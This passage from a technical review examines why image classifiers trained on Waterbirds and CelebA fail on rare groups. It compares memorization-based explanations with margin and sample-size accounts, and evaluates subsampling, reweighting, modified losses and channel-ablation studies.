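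A sharper test of the memorization hypothesis would delete only the majority examples whose core features point to the wrong label, about 428 in the baseline simulation. A model using the core features would then have to memorize about 48 examples, while one using the spurious attribute would have to memorize 300, even though the attribute would still match the label in 88% of the remaining data. If the number of examples to memorize determines which features a model uses, large models should switch mainly to the core features although the groups are still unbalanced.

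### An explanation from the tails of the data

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) explains the benefit without memorization. A maximum-margin classifier places its boundary midway between the outermost points of the two classes, and a larger sample usually extends further. For example, the largest of 3,498 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3.6, while the largest of 56 is about 2.3. If two classes of these sizes lay along a line, the boundary would be about 0.65 standard deviations too close to the smaller class. Cutting the larger class to 56 would remove the shift.

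The argument depends on the shape of the distribution. If the distribution is uniform, even a small sample comes close to its limits, so discarding data makes almost no difference.

With unbalanced groups, the tails change the direction of the boundary. The two majority groups extend furthest towards each other, so the maximum-margin classifier mainly separates those two groups, which the spurious feature helps it do. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this happens when the majority's extra reach exceeds the distance the spurious feature creates between two groups with the same label. Subsampling then gives a lower worst-group error than ERM.

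Their simplest version has one core feature, one spurious feature and no noise features that a model could use to memorize examples, so subsampling can help without memorization. But two details make this a poor substitute for the 2020 explanation.

The theory predicts much smaller errors than those seen in practice, because it assumes that the classes move further apart as the sample grows, so that the training data stay separable. In Chaudhuri and colleagues' Gaussian example, with 3,498 examples in each majority group, even the classifier that uses the spurious feature would misclassify fewer than one in 10,000 new minority examples. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds in 2019 misclassified 40%.

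The theory and the 2020 simulation also differ on how the spurious feature's strength affects the model. The theory predicts that the maximum-margin classifier will ignore the spurious feature if it separates the groups by much more than the extra distance that majority examples extend beyond minority ones, because using it would put minority examples far on the wrong side. In the simulation, cleaner spurious features made large models do worse. Memorization accounts for the difference, since a model that can fit the minority through noise doesn't have to move the boundary to accommodate it.

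Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested real images. They took the last-layer features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, reduced them from 2,048 dimensions to the four that explained about 99% of the variance, and trained a linear classifier on them.

| Dataset | Features | Worst-group accuracy, all data | Worst-group accuracy, subsampled |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | All 2,048 | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds | Four | 66% | 89% |
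| CelebA | All 2,048 | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA | Four | 40% | 83% |

A linear classifier with four input features has almost no capacity to memorize pictures, yet subsampling helped it as much as it helped the full classifier. This is good evidence that subsampling can work without memorization in the last layer. The evidence is weaker for the whole network, because Chaudhuri and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the full training set. The earlier layers could already have memorized minority pictures and affected the classifier through those four features.

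### How much the majority examples are worth

Other explanations are based on the number of examples. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) shows that, with unlimited data, subsampling and upweighting lead to the same classifier, so any difference between them must come from having a finite sample.

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) gives a reason why discarding data may cost little. When class proportions differ between training and testing, and nothing restricts the form of the classifier, no method can guarantee an excess error below

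$$\frac{1}{600\, n_{\text{min}}^{1/3}},$$

however many majority examples it has. Halving this limit takes eight times as many minority examples. The argument has no need of memorization, but it also gives no reason for upweighting to do worse than subsampling.

Upweighting does better than discarding examples in some settings. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyzes last-layer retraining with unbalanced classes and finds much higher error in both classes after subsampling than with a weighted loss. Subsampling increases the number of features per training example, by a factor of five if the smaller class makes up 10% of the data. Discarding examples therefore helps only when weighting fails for some other reason.

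### Losses that change the limit

Training can also reach a different limit without discarding data. The usual weights do not affect the limit because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, so researchers have changed either the exponent or the tail itself.

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) introduced the vector-scaling loss, which changes the inside. This is the loss that Behnia and colleagues later analyzed for spurious correlations. For an example in group $g$ with margin $t$, the loss is

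$$\ell_{\text{VS}} = \omega_g \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta_g t + \iota_g}\right) \approx \omega_g e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g t},$$

where the approximation holds for large margins. The weight $\omega_g$ and the added constant $\iota_g$ combine into a constant factor, which drops out like the usual weights. But $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin itself, so its effect grows as the margin grows. Training now maximizes the smallest value of $\Delta_g t$, which is equivalent to requiring a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$ from every example. Setting $\Delta_g$ to 0.9 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority gives the ninefold minority margins of the earlier worked example.

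*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* replaces the exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/t^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, an example with a margin of 10 contributes 1.44 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 12, and the ratio is still 1.44 after the weights double. Under the logistic loss it rises from about 7 to about 55. The closest examples therefore never take over completely, and every example keeps some influence on the final direction,

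$$\hat{\theta}_\alpha = \underset{\|\theta\|_2 = 1}{\arg\min}\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{\left(y^{(i)}\, \theta \cdot x^{(i)}\right)^\alpha},$$

where the minimum is over classifiers that fit every training example. The example weights $w_i$ remain in the formula.

The weights may have to be much larger than the imbalance ratio. For a problem with two unbalanced classes and $\alpha = 1$, the same paper proves that test error approaches zero if the weight on the smaller class is about the cube of that ratio. When training examples are nearly at right angles to each other, minimizing the sum above gives margins proportional to the cube root of the weights, so a weight of 62 makes a margin only about four times as large. To make minority margins larger by the full imbalance ratio, as the vector-scaling loss does, the weight has to be the cube of that ratio.

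The paper compares these methods on 2% of CelebA, using ResNet-50 networks that fitted every training picture. The smallest group had 33 pictures, so subsampling kept only 132 in total.

| Training method | Average accuracy, balanced test set | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic loss, no weights | 79.6% | 43.1% |
| Vector-scaling loss | 82.6% | 51.3% |
| Polynomial tail, weighted | 82.4% | 53.3% |
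| Logistic loss, robust optimization | 84.8% | 60.4% |
| Polynomial tail, robust optimization | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| Logistic loss, subsampling | 82.3% | 72.1% |

Weighting the logistic loss gave the same 43.1% with an identical standard error, which may be a misprint. Both modified losses helped, but the better one closed only about a third of the gap between the unweighted model and subsampling. Subsampling therefore probably does more than restore the influence of the weights. The comparison is noisy, since the subsampling result has a standard error of 8.6 points. The weighted polynomial loss also targets average accuracy on balanced data rather than worst-group accuracy.

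Larger weights also have a drawback. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2024) found that when a linear model with a spurious feature fits all its training data, changing the size of the importance weights trades average accuracy against worst-case accuracy.

### Fine-tuned pretrained models

Careful tuning almost removes the difference between subsampling and reweighting. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling with group-balanced batches. These batches draw equally from every group at each training step, which amounts to reweighting on average. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training. One of their datasets,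 CivilComments, contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of demographic identities.

| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, group-balanced batches | Worst-group accuracy, subsampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 84.3% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CivilComments | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The difference between the two methods returned when Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with group-balanced batches and by only 1.5 points with subsampling.

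They point out that stopping early makes balanced batches resemble subsampling. Their best model trained this way on Waterbirds stopped after three epochs. If each epoch draws as many pictures as the training set contains, training had used about 64% of the landbirds on land at least once, but each waterbird on land about 64 times.

Hill and colleagues found a similar contrast in more recent experiments. During long fine-tuning on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply with both group-balanced batches and upweighting, but not with subsampling. On Waterbirds, upweighting caused only a mild decline. The 2020 contrast therefore still holds for pretrained models trained for a long time with little regularization, though its size depends on the dataset.

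The maximum-margin limit is unlikely to be the direct cause. When Hill and colleagues retrained a last layer for ten times the usual number of steps, it still had not reached the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments. However, the effect of upweighting can fade long before training reaches its limit.

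Upweighting can also work well. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), retraining with more sampling weight on suspected minority pictures raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. This was a single run with no comparison to subsampling.

Giving each group equal total weight is not always best. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), the best models were trained with unequal total group weights. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) explains why for linear regression with two groups. Weights that match the test proportions minimize bias, while weights that match the training proportions minimize variance, so with limited data the best choice lies in between.

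In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) discarded part of the larger class and used balanced batches to correct the remaining imbalance. This combination gave better worst-group accuracy than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but on CelebA, discarding examples until the classes were equal worked best.

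## Do networks measurably memorize minority examples?

Sagawa and colleagues inferred memorization from error rates. Others have looked for it more directly, by estimating how much a network's prediction on an image depends on having trained on that image, and by switching off parts of the network to see which predictions change.

### Self-influence

The most literal test is to leave one picture out, train again and see whether the network still gets that picture right. Bayat and colleagues define the self-influence of example $i$ as

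$$\text{self-influence}(i) = \hat{p}_{D}(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{p}_{D \setminus i}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $D$ is the training set and $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label. Suppose a network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.98 for a certain waterbird on land, but only 0.15 when that picture is missing from training. Its self-influence is 0.83. For a typical landbird on land the two numbers might be 0.99 and 0.98, because thousands of similar pictures remain.

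Training is partly random, so a reliable estimate of memorization takes many runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) put the number at about $n/\sigma^2$ for $n$ examples and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. For Waterbirds and a standard deviation of 0.1, that would be about 480,000 runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained a few thousand networks on random 70% subsets of their training data and, for each example, compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

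Bayat and colleagues used a much cheaper approximation called TRAK. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as linear near its trained weights. Each example then becomes a gradient, which lists how its score would change with each weight, and a random projection shortens this very long list. What remains is a logistic regression, for which statisticians have a formula for the effect of deleting an example. Apart from a final step that sets small scores to zero, the self-influence of example $i$ is

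$$\phi_i^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i \,(1 - p_i),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient, the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability of the correct label. The first factor is large when few other training examples have similar gradients. The second is large when the network fits the example poorly. TRAK averages each factor over several networks.

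On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues found higher scores for the minority groups than for the majority groups under ERM. Group distributionally robust optimization lowered the minority scores somewhat, particularly for waterbirds on land. The memorization hypothesis predicts both results, but the two factors in the score's formula can also be high for minority examples without memorization.

Rarity alone raises the first factor, even without a spurious correlation. If the pictures in each group share one gradient direction that no other group has, the factor is one divided by the group's size, so it is 62 times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

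Feldman and Zhang found many high scores in data with no planted spurious correlation. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had an estimated self-influence of 0.3 or more. These were a mix of atypical pictures, outliers and labeling mistakes. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures. In 1,641 cases, a high-scoring training picture substantially raised accuracy on a particular test picture, usually one that looked similar. A high score can therefore mean that a picture is the only one of its kind in the training set and that it helps the network classify new pictures of that kind correctly.

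The second factor depends on when a network learns an example, and networks tend to learn minority examples late. Bayat and colleagues applied TRAK to checkpoints saved during training. At an early checkpoint, $p_i$ will be low for a picture of a waterbird on land, whether the network later memorizes the picture or learns the shape of the bird.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi examined this problem for scores based on an example's loss, such as its average loss over training, a common stand-in for self-influence. In their model of a network that relies on the spurious feature early in training, the expected loss is at first below $\log 2$ for every majority example and above it for every minority example, however easy the core feature is to recognize. On Waterbirds, removing the background changed a difficulty score considerably,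 so a common bird could score higher than an unusual one just because of its background. High minority scores are therefore linked to the mismatch between bird and background, not just to odd-looking birds, and they reflect the network's early reliance on the background more than how it eventually fits the image.

TRAK could provide a more precise test, because it also estimates how each training picture affects predictions for other pictures. If leaving out one waterbird on land changed the prediction for that picture but not for other waterbirds on land, the network would have fitted it using details specific to that picture. Bayat and colleagues reported only the self-influence scores.

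### Switching off channels

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You and colleagues looked for memorization in a ResNet-50 they had trained on Waterbirds with ERM. For each group, they computed the gradient of the loss on that group's training images and chose up to three channels with the largest gradients. They then set those channels' weights to zero and measured how much the group's training accuracy changed. It changed by up to 11.96 points for the minority groups and up to 2.15 points for the majority groups. The 11.96-point change corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water.

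These absolute changes do not distinguish gains from losses. But You and colleagues also gave the chosen channels small random weights, which has almost the same effect as zeroing them. Training accuracy then fell by 2 to 12 points in both minority groups every time, while majority accuracy sometimes rose.

Memorization is not the only possible reason. A network that barely gets a picture right will get it wrong after a small disturbance, and minority pictures probably lie closer to the boundary between the labels. Removing almost any important channel might then hurt them more. New minority pictures should be just as fragile, though, so comparing training and test accuracy helps to separate the two explanations. You and colleagues made this comparison for the channels with the largest weights, which are the same for every group:

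| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on water, training | Landbirds on water, test | Waterbirds on land, training | Waterbirds on land, test |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

The entries are absolute changes in percentage points. For waterbirds on land, training accuracy changed far more than test accuracy, which is the study's best evidence that some channels hold details of particular training pictures. This evidence rests on very few pictures, since 10.72 points is six out of 56. The results for landbirds on water are less clear, because zeroing more channels changed training accuracy less, and zeroing three channels changed test accuracy more than training accuracy.

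The influential channels were in several layers, including early ones. Feldman and Zhang reached a compatible conclusion by retraining only the last layer on each subset and keeping the rest of a fully trained network fixed. Their method then completely failed to detect memorized examples. Most memorization therefore seems to happen before the last layer, and Chaudhuri and colleagues' test with four features could not rule out memorization there.

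### Errors that were already there in training

The network in this experiment did not interpolate. It got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong in training:

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% |

The training error was about 81% as large as the test error for landbirds on water and 71% as large for waterbirds on land. Memorization can't explain the error already present in training, because the network gets memorized pictures right there. It could explain at most the gap of 12 to 13 points between training and test error.

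This gap also gives a rough estimate of how many pictures the network memorized. If the training pictures were no easier than the test pictures, the network would have got about 66 of the 184 landbirds on water right without memorizing any. It got 88 right, a surplus of 22. For waterbirds on land the surplus is about seven. Zeroing up to three channels changed the results for about as many pictures as the surplus, which would fit the idea that it erased the memorized ones. But zeroing five channels changed training accuracy on landbirds on water by 20.72 points, or about 38 pictures. That is well above the surplus, so zeroing channels must also disrupt ordinary classification.

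You and colleagues' network did not fit all its training pictures and misclassified 96 landbirds on water, possibly because they kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This makes it closer to the strongly regularized ERM network of 2019 than to the 2019 ResNet-50 that fitted every training picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes models that often had perfect training accuracy on minority groups and still failed on them in testing. The memorization hypothesis is about such networks.

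### Searching one picture at a time

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) used a search that fits the definition of memorization more closely. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) had developed it for use on mislabeled examples. For a single picture, the search removes channels one at a time, choosing each to raise the loss on that picture as much as possible while keeping the loss on a random batch of other pictures low. It stops when the network changes its answer for the picture. The fewer channels this takes, the more the prediction depends on a small part of the network that matters little for other pictures.

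Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the search to a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA with ERM, using 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. The search found considerably fewer critical channels for blond men. Removing a blond man's critical channels also affected worst-group training accuracy less than removing those of someone from another group, and in about 75% of cases it improved worst-group accuracy on new pictures.

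The two channel studies seem to disagree about training accuracy. You and colleagues found channels whose removal changed it a lot for the minority, while Nanfack and Belilovsky found that removing channels critical to minority pictures hardly affected it. But the two procedures pick out different channels:

| | You and colleagues | Nanfack and Belilovsky |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Waterbirds (mainly) | CelebA |
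| Channels chosen using | The loss of a whole group | The loss of one picture |
| Limit on side effects | None | Loss on a random batch must stay low |
| Number removed | One to three in the main test | As many as it takes to change one answer |
| Smallest minority group | 56 pictures | 1,387 pictures |

A search based on a whole group's loss favors channels that many of the group's pictures depend on, so it should produce a large change in group accuracy. A search for channels that matter to only one picture should change little else, and misclassifying one more blond man lowers his group's training accuracy by only 0.07 points. But the search method does not fully explain the small effect. Blond men would make up less than 1% of a random batch, so the search did little to preserve the predictions for other blond men. Those predictions mostly stayed the same anyway, as one would expect if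 the network had fitted each man through details specific to his picture.

The 75% result is harder to interpret. If the channels held only one man's details, removing them should make little difference to accuracy on new pictures of blond men. An improvement means the channels also interfered with new pictures. But the search tends to select channels whose removal lowers the loss on other pictures, which might improve test accuracy by itself. Nanfack and Belilovsky tested only channels critical to blond men, so there is no baseline for how often removing channels critical to other people would help.

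### Memorization-aware training

If memorization causes poor worst-group accuracy, training that discourages it should help. Bayat and colleagues designed a method to do this, called memorization-aware training. It relies on held-out predictions, which are a network's predictions for pictures it was not trained on. They split the training set in half, trained a network on each half and had each network predict the labels of the other half. If a network classifies a held-out waterbird on land as a landbird, that picture is probably an exception to whatever rule the network has learned.

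The final network then trains with a shifted loss,

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \ell\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(f(x_i) + \log p^{\text{ho}}(\cdot \mid x_i)\right),\, y_i\right),$$

where $f(x_i)$ contains the network's scores for each label, the softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $p^{\text{ho}}$ contains the held-out probabilities after a calibration step. The calibration replaces a held-out answer with the frequency of each true label among pictures that received that answer.

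If 95% of the pictures that the held-out networks confidently classify as landbirds are landbirds, each of these pictures starts with a shift of $\log 19 \approx 2.9$ toward "landbird". Before the final network has learned anything, this shift gives the correct label a probability of 95% for the landbirds and 5% for the waterbirds. Each waterbird therefore has 19 times as much effect on the first training steps as each landbird. Because the shift already supplies the background's prediction, learning the background again reduces the loss little, and the network has more to gain from learning the bird.

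The method greatly improved worst-group accuracy. In the comparison below, some methods used group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop:

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Memorization-aware training | Validation | 88.1% | 90.5% |
| Logit correction | Validation | 90.5% | 88.1% |
| Memorization-aware training | None | 88.1% | 89.9% |
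| Robust optimization, inferred groups | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Robust optimization, true groups | Training and validation | 86.5% | 88.3% |

With validation labels, average accuracy fell from 97.3% under ERM to 90.4% on Waterbirds, and from 95.6% to 92.4% on CelebA. Self-influence scores on Waterbirds also fell and became similar for the majority and minority groups.

The other rows of the table make it doubtful that these gains come from targeting memorization itself. Logit correction shifts the scores in much the same way, but takes the shift from a deliberately biased network rather than from held-out predictions. The method with inferred groups uses held-out mistakes only to guess which examples belong to the minority, then applies ordinary robust optimization, and it does about as well. All these methods find the exceptions to the spurious rule and make them count for more. The fall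 in self-influence could also be a result of the improvement rather than its cause, because a network that has learned to recognize birds can classify the exceptions without memorizing them.

Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting scores has a more lasting effect than reweighting. In their small logistic regression, shifting changed the classifier that training converged to, while reweighting did not. But the shift in that experiment grew in proportion to the size of the classifier's weights. The shift in memorization-aware training stays fixed, so its effect should fade like that of a fixed example weight. The method also stops training when worst-group accuracy on validation data no longer improves, which probably helps preserve the effect.

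### Fine-tuning against a pruned copy

You et al. tried to counteract memorization in networks already trained with ERM. At the start of each further epoch, they copied the network and zeroed the 0.01% of the copy's neurons with the largest weights or gradients. They then trained the original so that its features for a picture matched the copy's features for a differently cropped or rotated version of the same picture. A network that depends on the zeroed neurons can't match those features well, so the training should make the network less likely to store minority pictures in those neurons.

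Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 24 points with the better method of choosing neurons in each case. The experiments also included a different kind of image network, the vision transformer ViT-Small.

| Network and dataset | ERM | Neurons chosen by gradient | Neurons chosen by weight size |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
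| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

Much of this gain may be unrelated to the chosen neurons, because the fine-tuning also replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a squared-error loss. When You and colleagues kept cross-entropy, the 16.87-point gain for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds shrank to 7.32 points. The gradient version selects neurons using the training pictures with the highest loss, and You and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure implicitly gives such pictures more emphasis.

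You et al. gained 10.43 points when they chose which neurons to zero using minority pictures alone, compared with 12.62 when they used the worst-predicted pictures in the whole training set. With twice as many neurons zeroed, the gains were about 2 and 14 points, respectively. If the benefit came from disrupting memorization of the minority, using minority pictures alone should have worked especially well. You et al. tested many variations of their method, but none zeroed randomly chosen neurons, which would have shown whether the choice matters at all.

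### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues developed example-tied dropout, a training method that separates memorization from emphasis on hard examples. It divides the neurons in a layer into a shared set, which is active for every training example, and a private set, from which each example activates its own fixed selection. Details of one example can then accumulate in neurons that few other examples use, and switching off the private neurons after training should erase those details.

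Maini and colleagues tested the method on data with some wrong labels, which a network can fit only by memorizing. Switching off the private neurons cut accuracy on the mislabeled training examples from 100% to 0.1% on MNIST and from 99% to 3% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on correctly labeled examples changed little, and the ones the network then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous.

Nanfack and Belilovsky applied the method, which they call FairDropout, to a ResNet-50 on CelebA. At one point in the network, all pictures shared a fifth of the channels, and each picture also used a fifth of the remaining, private channels. With private channels active, worst-group test accuracy leveled off at about 45%, as it did under ordinary ERM. It was about 80% when all the private channels were switched off.

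This is better evidence for memorization than the gains from the other two methods, because both figures come from the same trained weights and the training used an ordinary loss that gave blond men no extra emphasis. Having fewer active channels is unlikely to explain the difference, since small networks trained with ERM did no better on the worst group than large ones in the 2020 experiments. But switching off four fifths of the channels also changes the signals that reach later layers, and that change could have the same effect as Menon and colleagues' threshold adjustments.

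The result also depends on how many channels are shared. When each picture used a tenth of the private channels, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 71.7% with a fifth of the channels shared but only 56.1% with half shared, perhaps because a larger shared set can memorize pictures too. On Waterbirds, Nanfack and Belilovsky found that example-tied dropout added little to retraining the last layer on validation data with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% with both and 89.0% with retraining alone.

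## How well does the explanation fit Waterbirds and CelebA?

The toy models describe the imbalance in a dataset with a single number, the majority fraction. In Waterbirds, the background matches the label for landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the majority fraction is

$$\frac{3{,}498 + 1{,}057}{4{,}795} \approx 95.0\%.$$

In CelebA, blond hair goes with being a woman, so the matching groups are blond women and non-blond men:

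$$\frac{22{,}880 + 66{,}874}{162{,}770} \approx 55.1\%.$$

Waterbirds fits the explanation well on this measure, because large models in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues already did badly at a majority fraction of 90%. CelebA, with a majority fraction of 55%, does not fit. At that fraction, a classifier using the mixture of features that leaves the fewest examples to memorize would get about 18% of new minority examples wrong, barely more than the 16% for one that uses only the core features. Large models in the simulation even beat small ones when the groups were the same size. But the large reweighted networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA got more than 60% of blond men wrong.

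The toy models fail here because they assume two minority groups of equal size. In CelebA, non-blond women make up 44.0% of the training set and blond men 0.9%. By Idrissi and colleagues' counts, 24.2% of the women are blond, compared with 2.0% of the men. A network can therefore use gender to predict the label almost perfectly for men, but much less reliably for women.

### Predictions from the four group sizes

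The idea of memorizing as few examples as possible can still apply to CelebA if we use all four group sizes instead of the majority fraction. Suppose that the core feature $x$ has mean 1 for blond people and −1 for everyone else, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that the network recognizes gender without error. The rule that misclassifies the fewest training examples, and so leaves the fewest to memorize, predicts "blond" when

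$$\frac{2x}{\sigma^2} + \log\frac{n_{\text{blond},\,a}}{n_{\text{non-blond},\,a}} > 0,$$

where $a$ is the person's gender and each $n$ is the size of a group. The logarithm is about −1.1 for women and −3.9 for men, so a man's picture needs much stronger evidence of blond hair to get that label.

The noise variance is the only unknown. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained with ERM has an accuracy of 46.9% on blond men and 95.3% on average. A noise variance of 0.55, chosen to match the first figure, gives 47% on blond men and 95.3% on average.

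The formula also predicts the effect of balancing the data. Balancing the classes adds about 1.7 to both logarithms, and balancing all four groups sets both to zero. In the table below, the measurement for balanced classes comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network. The other two measurements come from Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Balance of the data | Calculated accuracy on blond men | Measured worst-group accuracy | Measured on |
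|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 47% (fitted) | 46.9% | ResNet-50, ERM |
| Equal classes | 71% | 74.1% | ConvNeXt-V2, fine-tuned after discarding non-blond people |
| Equal groups | 91% | 88.3% | ResNet-50, last layer retrained |

The close agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculation is very simple and the measurements come from different kinds of training. The calculation also doesn't depend on memorization. The rule with the fewest expected mistakes on the training data also has the highest average accuracy on new data, and a network could follow it while still misclassifying many blond men in training. The calculation therefore explains why accuracy on blond men is low under ERM, but not why it stays low in large networks when training gives blond men extra weight. Memorization could explain why it stays low.

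### Balancing only the classes

Balancing the classes requires knowing each example's class label, but not its spurious attribute. Idrissi and colleagues tried two methods, drawing equally from each class in every training batch and discarding examples until the classes were the same size.

| Training method | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% |
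| Class-balanced batches | 82.9% | 86.1% |
| Equal classes by discarding | 79.9% | 82.4% |

Idrissi and colleagues' ERM result on CelebA is far above the 46.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and the stopping point using worst-group accuracy on validation data, while Kirichenko and colleagues trained for a fixed 50 epochs. With this tuning, balancing the classes added only about three points on CelebA, where the standard deviations were two to four points.

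The tuning depends on group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models without them, by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy across their four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 13.1 points for class-balanced batches.

When LaBonte and colleagues trained without early stopping, the methods differed much more. On CelebA, class-balanced batches raised worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to no better than without balancing. Discarding images of non-blond people raised it without such a collapse. On Waterbirds, discarding images of landbirds lowered worst-group accuracy. The best result there, 81.1%, came from combining the two methods, with two landbird images for each waterbird image.

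Discarding examples from the larger class until the classes are equal helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds because of the group sizes. CelebA's smallest group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so this keeps all 1,387 of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. One of the small groups in Waterbirds, landbirds on water, belongs to the larger class, so discarding landbirds at random cuts it from 184 pictures to about 56.

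The majority fraction does not predict these effects. On CelebA, it rises from 55% to 71% when the classes are made equal in size, which should make large models do worse, but they do better. On Waterbirds, it stays at 95%, so it gives no reason to expect a change.

LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse on CelebA to overfitting. Class-balanced batches draw each blond man about 5.7 times as often as each non-blond person, so a long training run repeats the same few men many times. This explanation is close to the memorization hypothesis, which predicts that extra weight on these men will stop helping once the network can fit them individually. But LaBonte and colleagues did not measure memorization separately.

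### Birds without their backgrounds

A network that memorized the minority-group examples instead of learning to recognize birds should have trouble with a bird on a plain background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background. They tested each network on new pictures with backgrounds and on the same birds against uniform grey.

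| Training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks did almost equally well on grey backgrounds, regardless of how strongly bird type and background were correlated in training. Even the network trained without minority pictures recognized 94% of the birds in its worse class. The problem therefore arises when a bird and its background suggest different labels.

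Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a complete picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A network can clearly favour "waterbird" when the bird is on a plain grey background and still classify the complete picture as a landbird, because the forest behind the bird contributes a larger score in the other direction.

If a network misclassifies 4.5% of birds on grey backgrounds, as the last network in the table does, the formula for CelebA and the group sizes in Waterbirds imply errors of about 32% for waterbirds on land and 12% for landbirds on water. The ResNet-50 from 2019 had errors of 40% and 21%, so the formula ranks the two groups correctly but somewhat underestimates both errors.

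Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training networks to predict the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds alone, much like the original task. If backgrounds were a far cleaner signal than birds, the spurious-core information ratio would have been very low in the reversed task, which should have largely removed the problem. Since networks did poorly on the worst group in both tasks, the ratio for Waterbirds is probably nearer to 1 than to the 100 in the baseline simulation. At a ratio of 1, large models in the simulation still did worse than small ones, though by less.

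### Correcting the final classifier

If networks learn the core features but give them too little weight, changing only the final classifier should improve worst-group accuracy, and the two corrections by Menon and colleagues did improve it. Before applying the corrections, they found that the groups' features under ERM formed reasonably separate clusters and that the rare groups' scores were shifted by a consistent amount.

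Their threshold correction undoes such a shift. In the calculation for CelebA, the two logarithms correspond to these shifts. Removing them would raise accuracy on blond men from 47% to 91% without changing how well the network recognizes blond hair, but the correction requires the attribute of every new picture.

Retraining the last layer avoids that requirement. The version by Kirichenko and colleagues, called deep feature reweighting, has these steps:

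1. Train the whole network with ERM on the original training set.
2. Remove its last layer and use the remaining layers to turn each validation picture into a list of features.
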